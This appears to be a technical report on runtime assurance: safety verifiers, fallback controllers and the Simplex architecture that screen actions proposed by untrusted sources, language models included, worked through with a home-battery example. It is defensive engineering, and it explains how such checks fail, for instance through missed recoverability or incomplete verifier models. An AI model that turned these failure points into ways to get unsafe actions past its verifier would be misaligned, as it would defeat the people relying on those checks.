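# Safety guarantees that hold for any source of proposed actions

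## What are the proposal source, the verifier and the fallback?

A controller determines what a machine does next. Examples include a thermostat, an autopilot, and the software that charges and discharges a battery. Engineers can examine a simple controller thoroughly before they install it, but many of the controllers that perform best are too complicated for that, and some change with every software update. One long-standing approach is to let the complicated controller only suggest actions. A separate component checks each suggestion, and if the check fails, a simpler controller that engineers have verified acts instead.

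Names for these parts vary by field. In this report, the *proposal source* is the untrusted component that suggests actions, the *verifier* is the check on those suggestions, and the *fallback* is the controller that acts when no suggestion passes. The verifier and the fallback, together with the models and measurements they rely on, form the *trusted core*.

### A battery as a control problem

Picture a house with solar panels, a battery and a connection to the grid. The *state* is the information about the system that matters for what can happen next, which here is mostly the energy in the battery (its state of charge). An *action* is something the controller can choose, such as charging at a certain power. The controller itself is a procedure that turns the state, and perhaps other information such as the electricity price, into an action. Sacilotto, Bernardelli and Gualandi (2026), in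 *Emission-Aware Operation of Residential PV-Battery Systems*, describe the effect of an action with an equation that, in slightly simpler notation, reads

$$E_{\text{next}} = E + \left(\eta\, c - \frac{d}{\mu}\right) h$$

where $E$ is the stored energy at the start of a period, $E_{\text{next}}$ the stored energy at the start of the next one, $h$ the length of the period, $c$ the charging power and $d$ the discharging power. The efficiencies $\eta$ and $\mu$ are at most one, so the battery loses some energy in both directions. The grid covers whatever the panels and the battery do not supply, and absorbs any surplus.

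A *constraint* is a condition that every step must satisfy. The stored energy cannot fall below zero or exceed the battery's capacity, charging and discharging power have maximum values, and the household's contract limits its exchange with the grid. An executed step that breaks a constraint is a *violation*.

A system that satisfies every constraint now may still be unable to avoid violating one later. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the constraint because it has not hit the wall, but braking cannot prevent the collision. They therefore distinguish the set of states that satisfy the constraints from a smaller safe set, in which a given controller can keep the system indefinitely. A *recoverable state* is one from which the fallback can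 do this.

Batteries can have the same problem. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (Ruddick, 2026) compared several controllers on four test homes with real batteries, and required each battery to be full at a fixed time of day. A battery that is half empty a few minutes before the deadline has not missed it yet, but can no longer be filled in time. Every few seconds, Ruddick's software recalculated whether the battery could still be fully charged by the deadline, with some margin, and charged it at maximum power if not.

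### One pass of the loop

Suppose it is evening and the house is using more electricity than its panels produce. The source receives the state of charge and any other inputs the designer provides, and proposes discharging the battery at some power for the next period. The verifier uses the equation above to calculate the resulting state of charge and grid exchange, and compares both with the limits. It must also establish that the resulting state is recoverable. If the proposal passes every check, it becomes an *admitted action* and the battery executes it. Otherwise, the fallback chooses the action. The process then repeats with new measurements.

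*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the source propose several steps at once. The verifier simulates them in order and stops at the first that would break a constraint. The controller then executes the steps that passed, or only the first few of them if a further check on cost shortens the sequence. If no steps are admitted, the fallback supplies a single action, which the verifier also checks. Proposing several steps at once is meant to save time, because the fallback is an optimisation program that can be slow to run and each admitted step avoids one run of it.

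Some verifiers can modify an unsafe proposal instead of refusing it. Hobbs and colleagues describe mechanisms that make the smallest change needed for safety. The safety layer in Ruddick's test homes worked this way. Every five seconds, it could override the requested battery and car-charging powers if the house was about to exceed its main circuit breaker's limit.

That layer also shows why the trusted core has to include the models. A part is "trusted" only in the sense that the guarantee can fail if that part is wrong. The layer counted only active power, the part that does useful work, which amounts to a model in which the house draws nothing else. The test equipment also drew a lot of reactive power, which loads the wiring without doing work, and a breaker tripped. Ruddick rewrote the limit halfway through the experiment to cover both.

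### Four kinds of source

**A rule** fixes in advance what to do in each situation. The usual rule for home batteries, set out in *Averaging favors MPC* (2025), is to charge when the panels produce more than the house uses and discharge when the house uses more than they produce. This keeps the exchange with the grid at zero as far as the battery's limits allow. The rule needs no forecast, but it fails in cases its author did not foresee. The version that Sacilotto and colleagues tested never breaks the limit on grid imports, but only because that limit is higher than the largest load in their data. In a house with larger loads, somebody would have to switch appliances off.

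Rules that are sensible for their own devices can also interfere with each other. Ruddick combined the battery rule with another common one, which charges an electric car immediately at full power. Neither rule takes account of the circuit breaker the devices share, and on one day in late May the safety layer had to correct the car and battery powers in two separate periods.

**A forecast-based planner** predicts consumption, sunshine and prices over some horizon, computes the best schedule for that prediction, carries out the first part and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Its weak point is the prediction. The planner in *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (2026) uses the previous day's values as its forecast, and it performs worse than a schedule computed from the true values, mainly because of forecast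 errors and the limited information available when it plans.

In one of Ruddick's homes, a meter stopped recording for most of a day. The software then passed the surviving readings to the forecaster in the wrong order, and the forecaster predicted solar production around midnight. The planner optimised correctly for this false forecast, so it charged the car harder than it otherwise would have. The day cost about two euros more than in simulation.

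More planning does not always lead to better decisions. Sacilotto and colleagues found that, over more than eight months of real data, the plain battery rule came within 3.2% of the lowest carbon emissions achievable with perfect foresight. Schedules fixed in advance, and planners that decided before measuring the current period, did roughly 20 to 35% worse.

**A learned policy** is a mapping from states to actions that a training procedure has tuned on data or in simulation. It may be a large neural network or something much smaller. One of Ruddick's controllers consisted of short decision trees, which an algorithm selected by simulating a million candidates on data from January to March. The trees then ran from April to June. In one house the tree followed the ordinary battery rule until midnight and then charged the battery until mid-afternoon. That may well be a good strategy in winter,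 when there is little sun, but in spring it meant buying electricity that the panels could have provided later in the day.

That tree did poorly because the months it was trained on differed from the months it was used in, even though anybody could have read it and its rules look reasonable. Ruddick calculated that going back to the ordinary rule for that one battery would have made the learned trees cheaper overall than the rule-based controller.

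**A language model** can also be the proposal source, even without training for the task. Zhou and colleagues give the model a prompt with the hour, the state of charge, the highest grid import so far, the limits, a list of permitted actions and a short forecast of load, sunshine and price. The model must return a list of actions in a fixed format. It can make the same mistakes as any other source, and it can also return text with no usable list or an action that isn't permitted. Zhou and colleagues use a simple parser to read the answer, and they switch straight to the fallback if the parser can't read it.

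*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) uses a 2023 experiment on planning how to rearrange blocks as its running example. GPT-4's first attempts were valid for 40 of 100 problems. GPT-4 is an old model, so we can infer little about current models from this rate. Another result from the experiment matters more for the design of a verifier, because a verifier built from the same material as the proposal source can share its errors. When GPT-4 itself judged the plans, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones.

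### One safety case or four?

Because these failures have little in common, each kind of source seems to need its own *safety case*, a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. For a rule, an engineer could check each branch. A planner would need a bound on its forecast errors, and a learned policy would need evidence that the conditions of use resemble the training data. A language model would need extensive testing, probably repeated after every update. Very little of the evidence for one kind of source applies to another, so replacing the source means starting the safety case again.

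Samani and Atkeson develop a version of this source-by-source approach. Their system estimates how often a particular language model makes mistakes on a particular job, then uses the estimate to decide how often to check the model, how much weight to give it, and when to use something else. They acknowledge that an estimate holds only for the model, machine and kinds of input that produced it. They also note that a system that stops checking a model because it has been doing well will not detect when the model gets worse, and that an average error rate can hide a rare, very large error.

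Others claim that none of this is necessary for safety. Zhou and colleagues explicitly assume in their design that the source is unconstrained, that it may be "rule-based, forecast-based, learned, or LLM-based", and that every guarantee derives from the trusted parts alone. Hobbs and colleagues make the same claim for aircraft, vehicles and other physical systems. In their account, the guarantee holds for any primary controller (their name for the source), and engineers can change the controller without repeating the safety verification. If they are right, a single safety case covers all four kinds of source and any kind not yet built. The proof is only a few lines long, so most of the dispute is about its premises.

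Samani and Atkeson grant much of this. They accept that an independently verified mechanism, where one exists, works on whatever the language model produces, though a filter blocks only the violations its own model can predict. Hobbs and colleagues see the method as a way of increasing confidence in safety, and still want some confidence in the primary controller. This seems at odds with their own claim, since a guarantee that held for every source would make that extra confidence redundant. Their caution makes more sense given that the guarantee is about a mathematical model, and they say it lapses when the real system departs significantly from that model. A source that rarely proposes anything dangerous therefore still has some value, because safety then depends less on the verifier.

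The separation is older than language models, and control engineers have long used a form of it called the Simplex architecture. The software precedent is *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997), in which a host computer receives a program from a producer it has no reason to trust. The producer must attach a proof that the program obeys a safety policy set in advance. Before running the program, the host checks the proof quickly and without consulting anyone else, so the check does not depend on who wrote the program. In control, the verifier usually has to do its own checking, since a battery rule or a language model does not normally come with a proof. Control also needs a fallback, because a host can refuse a program and carry on as before, whereas a battery is always doing something, even if it is only sitting idle.

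### Safety is not performance

The claim concerns a *safety guarantee*, a promise that the system executes no step that breaks a stated constraint. It does not include a *performance guarantee*, a promise that the cost stays low. For example, charging the battery from the grid in the most expensive hour of the day may respect every limit. If a source kept proposing this, a verifier that checks only the constraints could approve it, and the household would get a large bill.

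Zhou and colleagues measure the cost side by *regret*, the extra cost of a run compared with letting the fallback decide every step:

$$R = \frac{J - J_F}{|J_F|}$$

Here $J$ is the cost of the run with the untrusted source and $J_F$ is the cost with the fallback alone. A regret of zero means the two costs are equal, and a negative regret means the run with the source had the lower cost. To keep regret low, the design needs its additional check on cost, which relies on an estimate of the remaining cost of the run. An error in this estimate can increase the cost, but it cannot let an unsafe action through, because the check on constraints never uses the estimate.

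The designer chooses where to draw the line between the two guarantees. In Ruddick's homes, the power drawn from the grid fell on both sides: the electricity contract charged for high peaks, so a high peak was a cost, and the circuit breaker set a maximum, so exceeding it was a violation. The harm from the planner that predicted sunshine at midnight and the tree trained on winter data was higher costs, which a safety guarantee does not limit.

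## Why does the safety proof never mention the source?

At every step, the controlled system executes either an admitted action or the fallback's action. The safety proof shows that either one leaves the system in a state from which it can stay safe, no matter where an admitted action came from. However, the verifier must check for more than an immediate violation, as a small battery example illustrates.

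### A battery that runs short an hour later

This example uses the house with the battery again and ignores conversion losses. The stored energy must stay between 1 and 10 kWh. The battery can discharge at up to 5 kW, and the grid can supply at most 4 kW. It is after sunset, and the battery holds 6 kWh at the start of hour 2. The house uses 4 kW in hour 2, 6 kW in hours 3 and 4, and at most 4 kW from hour 5 on.

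In hours 3 and 4 the house uses 2 kW more than the grid can supply, so the battery has to provide 2 kWh in each hour. It must still hold 1 kWh afterwards. It therefore needs at least 3 kWh at the start of hour 4 and at least 5 kWh at the start of hour 3.

Suppose the source proposes discharging 4 kWh in hour 2. That would leave 2 kWh in the battery, which is within the limits. But in hour 3 the house needs 6 kWh, the grid can supply 4, and the battery can provide only 1 before it reaches its minimum, so every possible action breaks a constraint.

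A verifier that checks only the limits admits this proposal, but one that checks recoverability refuses it because the remaining 2 kWh is less than the required 5. The fallback then decides. If it takes as much as it can from the grid and uses the battery only for the rest, it doesn't use the battery in hour 2, and the house gets through both difficult hours.

| Start of hour | Load in that hour | Lowest recoverable charge | Charge under the fallback | Charge after the proposal |
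|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 kW | 5 kWh | 6 kWh | 6 kWh |
| 3 | 6 kW | 5 kWh | 6 kWh | 2 kWh |
| 4 | 6 kW | 3 kWh | 4 kWh | no allowed action in hour 3 |
| 5 | at most 4 kW | 1 kWh | 2 kWh | |

Simulating one more hour would catch this proposal, but not a proposal to discharge 2 kWh, which leaves 4 kWh for hour 3 and 2 kWh for hour 4. The allowed actions run out only then. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives an abstract version with three states. The untrusted controller moves the system from the first state to the second, which breaks no constraint, but from there every controller leads to the third, which does. A longer lookahead would not solve the problem in general, because the path from the second state to the third could always be longer still.

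Whether a state is recoverable also depends on the fallback. The ordinary battery rule, which discharges whenever the house uses more than its panels produce, would be a bad fallback here. It would take even a full battery from 10 kWh to 6 in hour 2 and to 1 in hour 3, leaving too little for hour 4. With this rule as the fallback, no state at the start of hour 2 is recoverable.

The designers of a real home system faced a similar problem. In *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (2024), the fallback uses the ordinary rule for the battery but reruns the safety check to find how fast the car can charge, because a fixed command to charge at maximum power could have tripped the main circuit breaker.

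Reserves like the 5 kWh in the example also exist in practice. *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (2022) deals with batteries that must always hold enough energy to keep a local network running if it loses its grid connection. When the researchers removed the safeguard for this case, the learned controller let the charge fall below the safe level.

### The proof

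Let $s_t$ be the state at step $t$, and let $f(s, a)$ be the state that follows when the system executes action $a$ in state $s$. Let $F(s)$ be the fallback's action in state $s$, and let $R$ be a set of recoverable states. The proof has four premises:

1. The system starts in $R$.
2. If the verifier admits an action $a$ in a state $s$ in $R$, then executing $a$ breaks no constraint and $f(s, a)$ is also in $R$.
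3. For every state $s$ in $R$, executing $F(s)$ breaks no constraint and $f(s, F(s))$ is also in $R$.
4. The system executes only admitted actions and actions from the fallback.

The claim is that every state of the run is in $R$ and that no step is a violation. The proof is by induction, which means showing that the claim holds at the start and that each step preserves it. The first premise covers the start. For the step, assume that $s_t$ is in $R$ and let $a_t$ be whatever the source proposes. Then

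$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} f(s_t, a_t) & \text{if the verifier admits } a_t \\ f(s_t, F(s_t)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The next state is in $R$ by the second premise in the upper case and by the third premise in the lower case, and neither action breaks a constraint. The same argument then applies at $s_{t+1}$ and at every later step of the run.

The proof uses the proposal $a_t$ but not how the source chose it. The source could therefore pick actions at random, use the entire history of the run, or belong to somebody who has read the verifier's code and wants to cause damage. If an action can have several outcomes because of chance in the environment, the second and third premises must hold for each possible next state, and the rest of the proof stays the same.

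Engineers knew this result long before language models existed. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes it as background on the Simplex architecture. One verifier in that paper checks what would happen if the untrusted controller acted for one more interval and the fallback then took over for good. Miller and colleagues write out the induction in full. More recent work, such as *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026), calls it the "universal safety filter theorem", and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) gives essentially the same conditions. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) uses a stored plan in the induction. At each step the system has a sequence of actions that leads to a known safe set, and it accepts a proposed action only if it has a new such sequence to go with it.

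Miller and colleagues require that the set $R$ contain no unsafe state and that the fallback never lead out of it. Shrinking $R$ to add a safety margin breaks the second requirement if the fallback cannot maintain that margin. Suppose engineers approve only states with at least 5 kWh at the start of hour 2 and at least 7 kWh at the start of hour 3. Every approved state is recoverable, but from 6 kWh in hour 2 the fallback leads to 6 kWh in hour 3, which is not an approved state, so the third premise fails.

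### What "every reachable state" has to cover

Zhou and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that every action the system executes is feasible, for any proposal source. The proposition places no constraints on the source, but it assumes that at every reachable state the fallback returns a feasible action that the verifier admits. The proof follows immediately, because the controller executes a proposed action only if the verifier admits it. If the verifier admits none, the controller executes the fallback's action, which exists by assumption.

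This version uses no induction and no recoverable set, so it depends on the assumption that the fallback has a feasible action in every reachable state. Reachable states include those that admitted proposals lead to, so running the fallback alone is not enough to check the assumption. In the battery example, the fallback alone gives 6, 6, 4 and 2 kWh at the start of hours 2 to 5, and it has a feasible action in each of these states. But with a verifier that checks only the limits, admitted proposals can bring the battery to 2 kWh at the start of hour 3. The fallback has no feasible action there, so the assumption is false and the proposition does not apply.

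The assumption must therefore hold at every state that any sequence of admitted actions can reach, with fallback actions mixed in at any point. If it does, the set of these states can serve as $R$. The set contains the starting state, admitted and fallback actions keep the system inside it by definition, and the fallback always has a feasible action there. The assumption in Zhou and colleagues already contains the whole induction, so anyone using the proposition must establish that assumption for their own system.

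Proposing several steps at once does not avoid this problem. Any draft that begins by discharging 4 kWh fails in hour 3, whatever steps follow. A verifier that counted only broken limits as unsafe would cut the draft there but keep the first step, and the battery would still reach hour 3 with 2 kWh. So every state at which the controller can cut a draft short must be recoverable.

Tests can easily miss the problem. Zhou and colleagues tried an adversary that knew the entire trusted core and proposed the actions that would break constraints most severely. The verifier refused all of them. This is good evidence for the verifier, but the fallback therefore chose every action, and the runs visited only states that the fallback reaches anyway. A second adversary proposed feasible but expensive actions. This is the more informative test of the assumption because the verifier admitted some of the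 proposals. No violation followed.

Zhou and colleagues check cost separately, and for that check they calibrate their error estimate on states from runs of the fallback alone. A mistake in the cost check only costs money, but relying on only those states in the safety argument could leave the fallback with no allowed action.

### Three sources, one proposal

Suppose three sources each propose discharging 4 kWh in hour 2. The first is a price rule that runs the house from the battery whenever electricity costs more than a set amount, and hour 2 is the most expensive hour of the evening. The second is a planner that forecasts 3 kW instead of 6 for hours 3 and 4, so its forecast gives no reason to save energy. The third is a language model that returned a correctly formatted list starting with 4, perhaps because it misread the load figures in its prompt.

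An engineer would have to fix each of the three sources differently, but the verifier does the same subtraction for all of them. Its inputs are the hour, the stored energy, the proposed discharge, the loads and the limits. It calculates that 2 kWh would remain, which is below the 5 kWh minimum, so it rejects the proposal. The fallback then buys 4 kWh from the grid, and all three runs reach hour 3 with 6 kWh stored. If the sources had each proposed discharging 1 kWh, the verifier would have admitted all three proposals because 5 kWh would remain.

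For the guarantee to hold, the verifier needs its own upper limit on the load, and that limit is part of the trusted core. If the verifier used the planner's forecast of 3 kW instead, it would calculate that the battery needs only 1 kWh at the start of hour 3, and it would admit the proposal.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes this separation explicit. Before it receives a proposal, the verifier works out the set of actions it would admit, using nothing from the source except what is already on record. In hour 2 of the example, this set is every discharge from 0 to 1 kWh. The source can then only choose from the set, and if the set contains no dangerous action, no method of choosing can produce one. The paper's safety bound stays the same even if the source has access to the admitted set and the true state of the system,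 while the verifier has only imperfect measurements, and even if the source is replaced in the middle of a run. The paper also allows for verifiers that sometimes err, which takes a more careful argument than the one above.

A source that is still learning is an extreme case of replacement, since each training update produces a new policy. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that the system stays in the safe set for any sequence of policies a learning algorithm produces, even if the first ones are no better than random. They assume that every training run starts in that set and that the verifier never fails.

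The verifier doesn't even need to see the proposed action. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) calculate how far the worst possible action could move the system in one control period. If that could take the system out of the recoverable set, the fallback takes over, whatever the untrusted controller proposed. In the battery example, the worst action in hour 2 discharges 5 kWh and leaves 1 kWh, so the fallback would act even if the source had proposed something harmless. The source would get control only if the battery were completely full.

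Some of this caution comes with any proof that ignores the source. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the untrusted controller would move back and forth between two safe states forever, but the fallback would cause a violation if it took over in the second. A verifier based on recoverable states never lets the untrusted controller make the first move, even though the controller is safe, because the proof can't rely on the controller moving back.

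### What testing the source would have to show

The alternative is to test the source until its error rate is low enough, and then execute its proposals directly. Suppose a source makes a dangerous proposal once in 1,000 steps on average, and its errors are independent of each other. The probability of at least one error in 1,000 steps is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

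At one decision per hour, 1,000 steps take about six weeks. The safety layer in Ruddick's homes runs every five seconds, so 1,000 steps take less than an hour and a half there.

Keeping the risk below 1% over a year of hourly decisions would require an error rate of about one in 870,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes around 2.6 million independent test steps without an error, or roughly 300 years of hourly decisions. Engineers could run the tests in simulation, but then they would have to trust a model of the battery and the house. A verifier also needs such a model, but it covers every source, while the tests would cover only one version of one source under conditions like those in the simulation.

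Independence is also a generous assumption. Errors tend to cluster because the cause of the first is often still present at the next step. A source can pass a long test in one season and then make the same mistake every day in another, as the decision tree trained on winter data did.

Oh and colleagues criticise a common approach to safe learning because it limits only the expected total of constraint violations, which can still allow a rare catastrophe in a single run. They require the probability of failure to be exactly zero.

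The source's error rate does not appear in the induction proof. When Zhou and colleagues let a language model with 12 billion parameters control the battery directly, it broke a constraint in 98% of runs. If the proof's premises hold, the system breaks no constraints with either this model or a source that errs once in 1,000 steps. The error rate still affects how often the system uses the fallback.

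### Is the result trivial?

The proof is short because it shows little more than that a system is safe if it executes only safe actions. The hard part is making the premises true, which is left to whoever builds the trusted core.

Some of the papers acknowledge this. Wan and colleagues put the hard part into a single assumption, a "design-time certificate" which guarantees that the system stays safe as long as it executes only suitable proposals and uses the fallback correctly. They say that their paper is not about how to compute the suitable actions. Miller and colleagues write that finding the recoverable set can be hard in general. They simulated five kinds of scenario, with cars and aircraft following a leader, and worked out the recoverable set for only one of them, a car keeping its distance from the car in front. In the others, the two standard methods they used for comparison checked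 only whether the predicted states were safe, and some of these runs ended in violations, as we would expect from the three-state example.

Timing is part of the difficulty, because the induction treats a step as a single jump, while a real verifier takes measurements at intervals and the system keeps moving in between. In *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, Nigam and Talcott (2023) treat two questions as proof problems: whether the verifier checks often enough, and whether the system can return to a low level of risk within a given time. They developed software to generate proofs for both.

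The guarantee also depends on the trusted parts continuing to run. Abdi and colleagues point out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the untrusted controller, so the guarantee fails if the operating system crashes and stops the fallback. In their design, the fallback calculates a safe command before the untrusted controller starts work, and the verifier replaces that command only if the untrusted controller's command passes. If a critical task takes longer than it ever should in normal operation, the whole computer restarts early enough for the task to run again before its deadline. They still have to assume that the verifier and the fallback contain no errors of their own, that faults never alter the sensor readings, and that the original software is stored in memory that nothing can overwrite.

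The objection is weaker because engineers do not routinely meet the premises. Checking only for broken limits over a short horizon is a popular design, and Miller and colleagues show that it does not guarantee safety. The premises failed for another reason in Ruddick's test home, where a breaker tripped because the verifier's model left out reactive power, so examining the controller that proposed the actions would not have revealed the cause.

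Moving the difficulty to the trusted core is also useful in itself if the core is easier to analyse than the sources. This is clearly true for the battery, because the recoverable set takes only a few additions to compute and stays valid until somebody changes the battery, the grid connection or the limit on the load. A new version of the language model doesn't affect it. But in the aircraft scenarios of Miller and colleagues, nobody had the recoverable set to begin with, and a short proof is of little help until somebody finds it.

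## How are the verifier and the fallback built?

The safety proof assumes a recoverable set, a reliable fallback and a sound verifier. For the battery, the recoverable set can be found with a few subtractions. Finding it for a moving machine is harder, because the machine's state includes speeds as well as positions. Engineers have several methods for such systems, some of which do nearly all the computation before the system starts, while others repeat most of it at every step.

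### The Simplex architecture

*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented Simplex as a way to introduce new control software while the system keeps running, and demonstrated it on a standard semiconductor manufacturing process. Lui Sha, who pioneered the design, summed it up in a 2001 article as "using simplicity to control complexity".

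Sha explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a program that sorts a list. A fast program that nobody has managed to verify sorts the list first. It can only rearrange the items, so it can't lose or invent any. A checker then reads through the result once to check the order. If the order is wrong, or if the fast program runs out of time, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever does the fast sorting, even a person. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex in similarly general terms, as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

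When controlling a machine, unlike when sorting, there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's verifier instead checks where the command would lead. It rejects any command that could take the system out of the region where the simple controller can stabilise it, and accepts every other command without establishing that it is correct.

Abdi and colleagues describe the original way to find that region:

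1. Engineers approximate the system by a linear model, $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ the command and $\dot{x}$ the rate at which the state changes.
2. They write the safety limits, and the limits of the motors and sensors, as linear constraints.
3. An optimisation program uses the model and the constraints to find two matrices, $K$ and $P$. The fallback is $u = Kx$. The matrix $P$ gives each state a score, $x^{T}Px$, which keeps falling while the fallback is in control.
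4. All states with a score below 1 satisfy the constraints. They form an ellipsoid, and the fallback can't leave it because it only ever lowers the score.

Take a cart on a short track as an example. It must stay within 1 metre of the centre, and its motor can accelerate it by at most 3 m/s² in either direction. Let $p$ be its position in metres from the centre and $v$ its velocity in metres per second. A suitable fallback sets the acceleration to $-p - 2v$, which pulls the cart towards the centre and damps its motion. One score that works with this fallback is

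$$1.5p^2 + pv + 0.5v^2$$

Under the fallback, the score falls at a rate of $p^2 + v^2$, so it keeps falling until the cart is at rest in the centre. When the score is below 1, the cart is on the allowed part of the track and the fallback needs an acceleration of no more than 3 m/s².

Suppose the cart is 0.4 metres from the centre and moving outwards at 0.7 m/s, which gives a score of about 0.77. The complex controller proposes accelerating outwards at full power for the next tenth of a second. This would take the cart to 0.485 metres and 1 m/s, where the score would be about 1.34. The verifier therefore rejects the proposal, and the fallback acts instead.

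The refusal is unnecessary. From 0.485 metres and 1 m/s, the fallback would stop the cart about 0.76 metres from the centre without exceeding the motor's limits. The method only finds an ellipsoid that fits inside the set of states the fallback can handle, and that set isn't itself an ellipsoid.

A less cautious verifier uses the one-interval check from the previous section. It predicts that the fallback can still keep the cart on the track after the complex controller acts for a tenth of a second. In the prediction, the score drops below 1 again after about half a second, and the prediction can stop there because the ellipsoid guarantees safety from then on. So the verifier admits the proposal. Hobbs and colleagues call a set explicit if engineers write it down in advance, like the ellipsoid, and implicit if they define it through a known backup manoeuvre.

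The verifier also needs a rule for returning control to the source. If it returns control as soon as the state looks acceptable, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which can make the system unstable even when each controller is stable on its own. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, therefore require a minimum wait after each switch to the fallback before returning control. Their system is a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of a planned path. The source is a learned policy, and the fallback is a standard geometric method that steers towards a point further along the path. They worked out how far the robot would stray under the fallback from different starting positions, and used this to decide when to switch. In simulations and some preliminary field tests, the robot stayed safe and performed about as well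 as existing methods.

### A recoverable set that grows

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, criticise much of the Simplex literature for assuming that the fallback and the switching rule are already verified. They instead compute a recoverable set. Their software starts from a small set of initial states and adds every state the fallback can reach from them, until no new ones appear. If none of these states breaks a constraint, the states together form the recoverable set. This set can be much smaller than necessary because the calculation overestimates where the system might go.

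Their system therefore enlarges the set while it runs. When the source proposes an action that leads outside the set, the software tries to prove that the fallback would be safe from the new state. If the proof succeeds, the software adds the new state to the set, along with the states the fallback passes through from there. If the proof fails, the software searches for a patch, a short sequence of actions that leads back into the set. Any patch it finds becomes part of the fallback. If it finds none, the fallback acts as usual.

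In one illustrative example, a quantity must stay between −3 and 8. It can rise by 2 or fall by 1 per step, and the source proposes actions to push it as high as possible. The recoverable set initially runs from −1 to 2. When the source proposes going from 2 to 4, the software proves that the fallback can handle 4 and extends the set. When the source proposes going to 6, the proof fails because the fallback has no rule for that value and would let the quantity keep rising past 8. The software then finds a patch, "down, down", which returns the quantity to 4. After one more repair, the set extends to 8.

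The source influences which states the software examines, but it can't add a state without a proof. The main drawback is the computing power required. If the machine can't complete the proofs during operation, engineers can collect the refused states and analyse them later, while the fallback acts in place of the source.

### Black-Box Simplex: verifying a plan instead of a controller

There is no direct way to construct a trusted fallback if the system or its constraints are nonlinear, according to Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their design does without a verified fallback controller. What it keeps in reserve is a plan, a list of commands that the verifier has already checked. At each step:

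1. The source proposes a command.
2. A second controller, which nobody has verified either, extends the command into a full plan.
3. The verifier predicts the result of the plan. If every state is allowed, and the system can safely repeat the last command forever, the plan replaces the one in reserve.
4. The system executes the first command of the plan in reserve and deletes it from the list. If only one command is left, it stays on the list and the system repeats it.

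The battery in the previous section's example holds 6 kWh at the start of hour 2. Suppose the reserve plan is to discharge 0, 2, 2 and then 0 kWh in every later hour. If the source proposes 1 kWh, the second controller can extend this to 1, 2, 2, 0. The charge falls from 6 to 5, 3 and 1 kWh, which is allowed, so the verifier accepts the new plan. If the source proposes 4 kWh, no continuation is allowed, so the verifier keeps the reserve plan and the battery discharges nothing in hour 2.

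The battery can stay safe even if the second controller is wrong. Suppose that controller is the ordinary battery rule, which empties the battery too early on this evening. The verifier rejects every plan it produces, so the battery follows the reserve plan and gets through the evening safely, but the source never gets control.

Mehmood and colleagues prove safety by the same kind of induction as before. They assume that the verifier accepts only plans that are safe forever and that the system starts with one such plan. They prove separately that the source keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the second controller finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the verifier accepts every safe plan.

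The meaning of "safe forever" depends on the system. A car can stop at the side of the road, while robots moving in two dimensions can stop accelerating once their paths no longer cross. In one simulation, twelve robots had to swap sides of a circle while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The verifier rejected ten proposals, and all the robots arrived without any two coming closer than 1.724 units.

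In another simulation, the second controller was a set of neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, based on a system designed mainly for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft and no verifier, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other. The verifier required a distance of 1,500 feet, and with it the smallest distance was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen. This method lets aircraft come almost as close as the constraint allows, so for real aircraft the required distance would have to include a margin for errors in the model.

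Verification adds computation at every step. If the model is exact, the verifier only has to simulate the plan once, but if there is uncertainty, it has to calculate the whole set of states that the system might reach. For seven robots with 28 state variables, this took a laptop about 1.5 milliseconds when the sensors were uncertain, and 2 milliseconds when there was a disturbance at every step. The sets also grow over time because a fixed list of commands can't react to what happens. A long plan can therefore fail the check even if a controller that reacts would be safe.

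The aircraft model needed more computation. It simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the system made a decision every two seconds. If a computer simulated fifteen aircraft one after another in those two seconds, it could cover only about seven seconds of each one's flight. Simulating longer manoeuvres would need parallel processing or faster code.

### Control barrier functions

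For verifiers that correct an unsafe proposal instead of refusing it, a *control barrier function* is one way to find the nearest safe action. It is a function $b(x)$ that is zero or positive exactly where the state $x$ is recoverable, and it acts as a measure of the distance to danger. The rule is that this distance may not shrink too fast:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\, b(x) \ge -\gamma\, b(x)$$

The designer chooses the positive constant $\gamma$. Far from the boundary, $b$ is large and the rule permits almost any action. Close to the boundary, the rule permits only a slow approach, and at the boundary $b$ can't decrease. The verifier executes the action $u$ that minimises $|u - u_{\text{proposed}}|^2$ among the actions that obey the rule.

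For example, suppose a position $x$ moves at speed $u$ and must not exceed 10. With $b(x) = 10 - x$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the rule becomes

$$u \le 0.5\,(10 - x)$$

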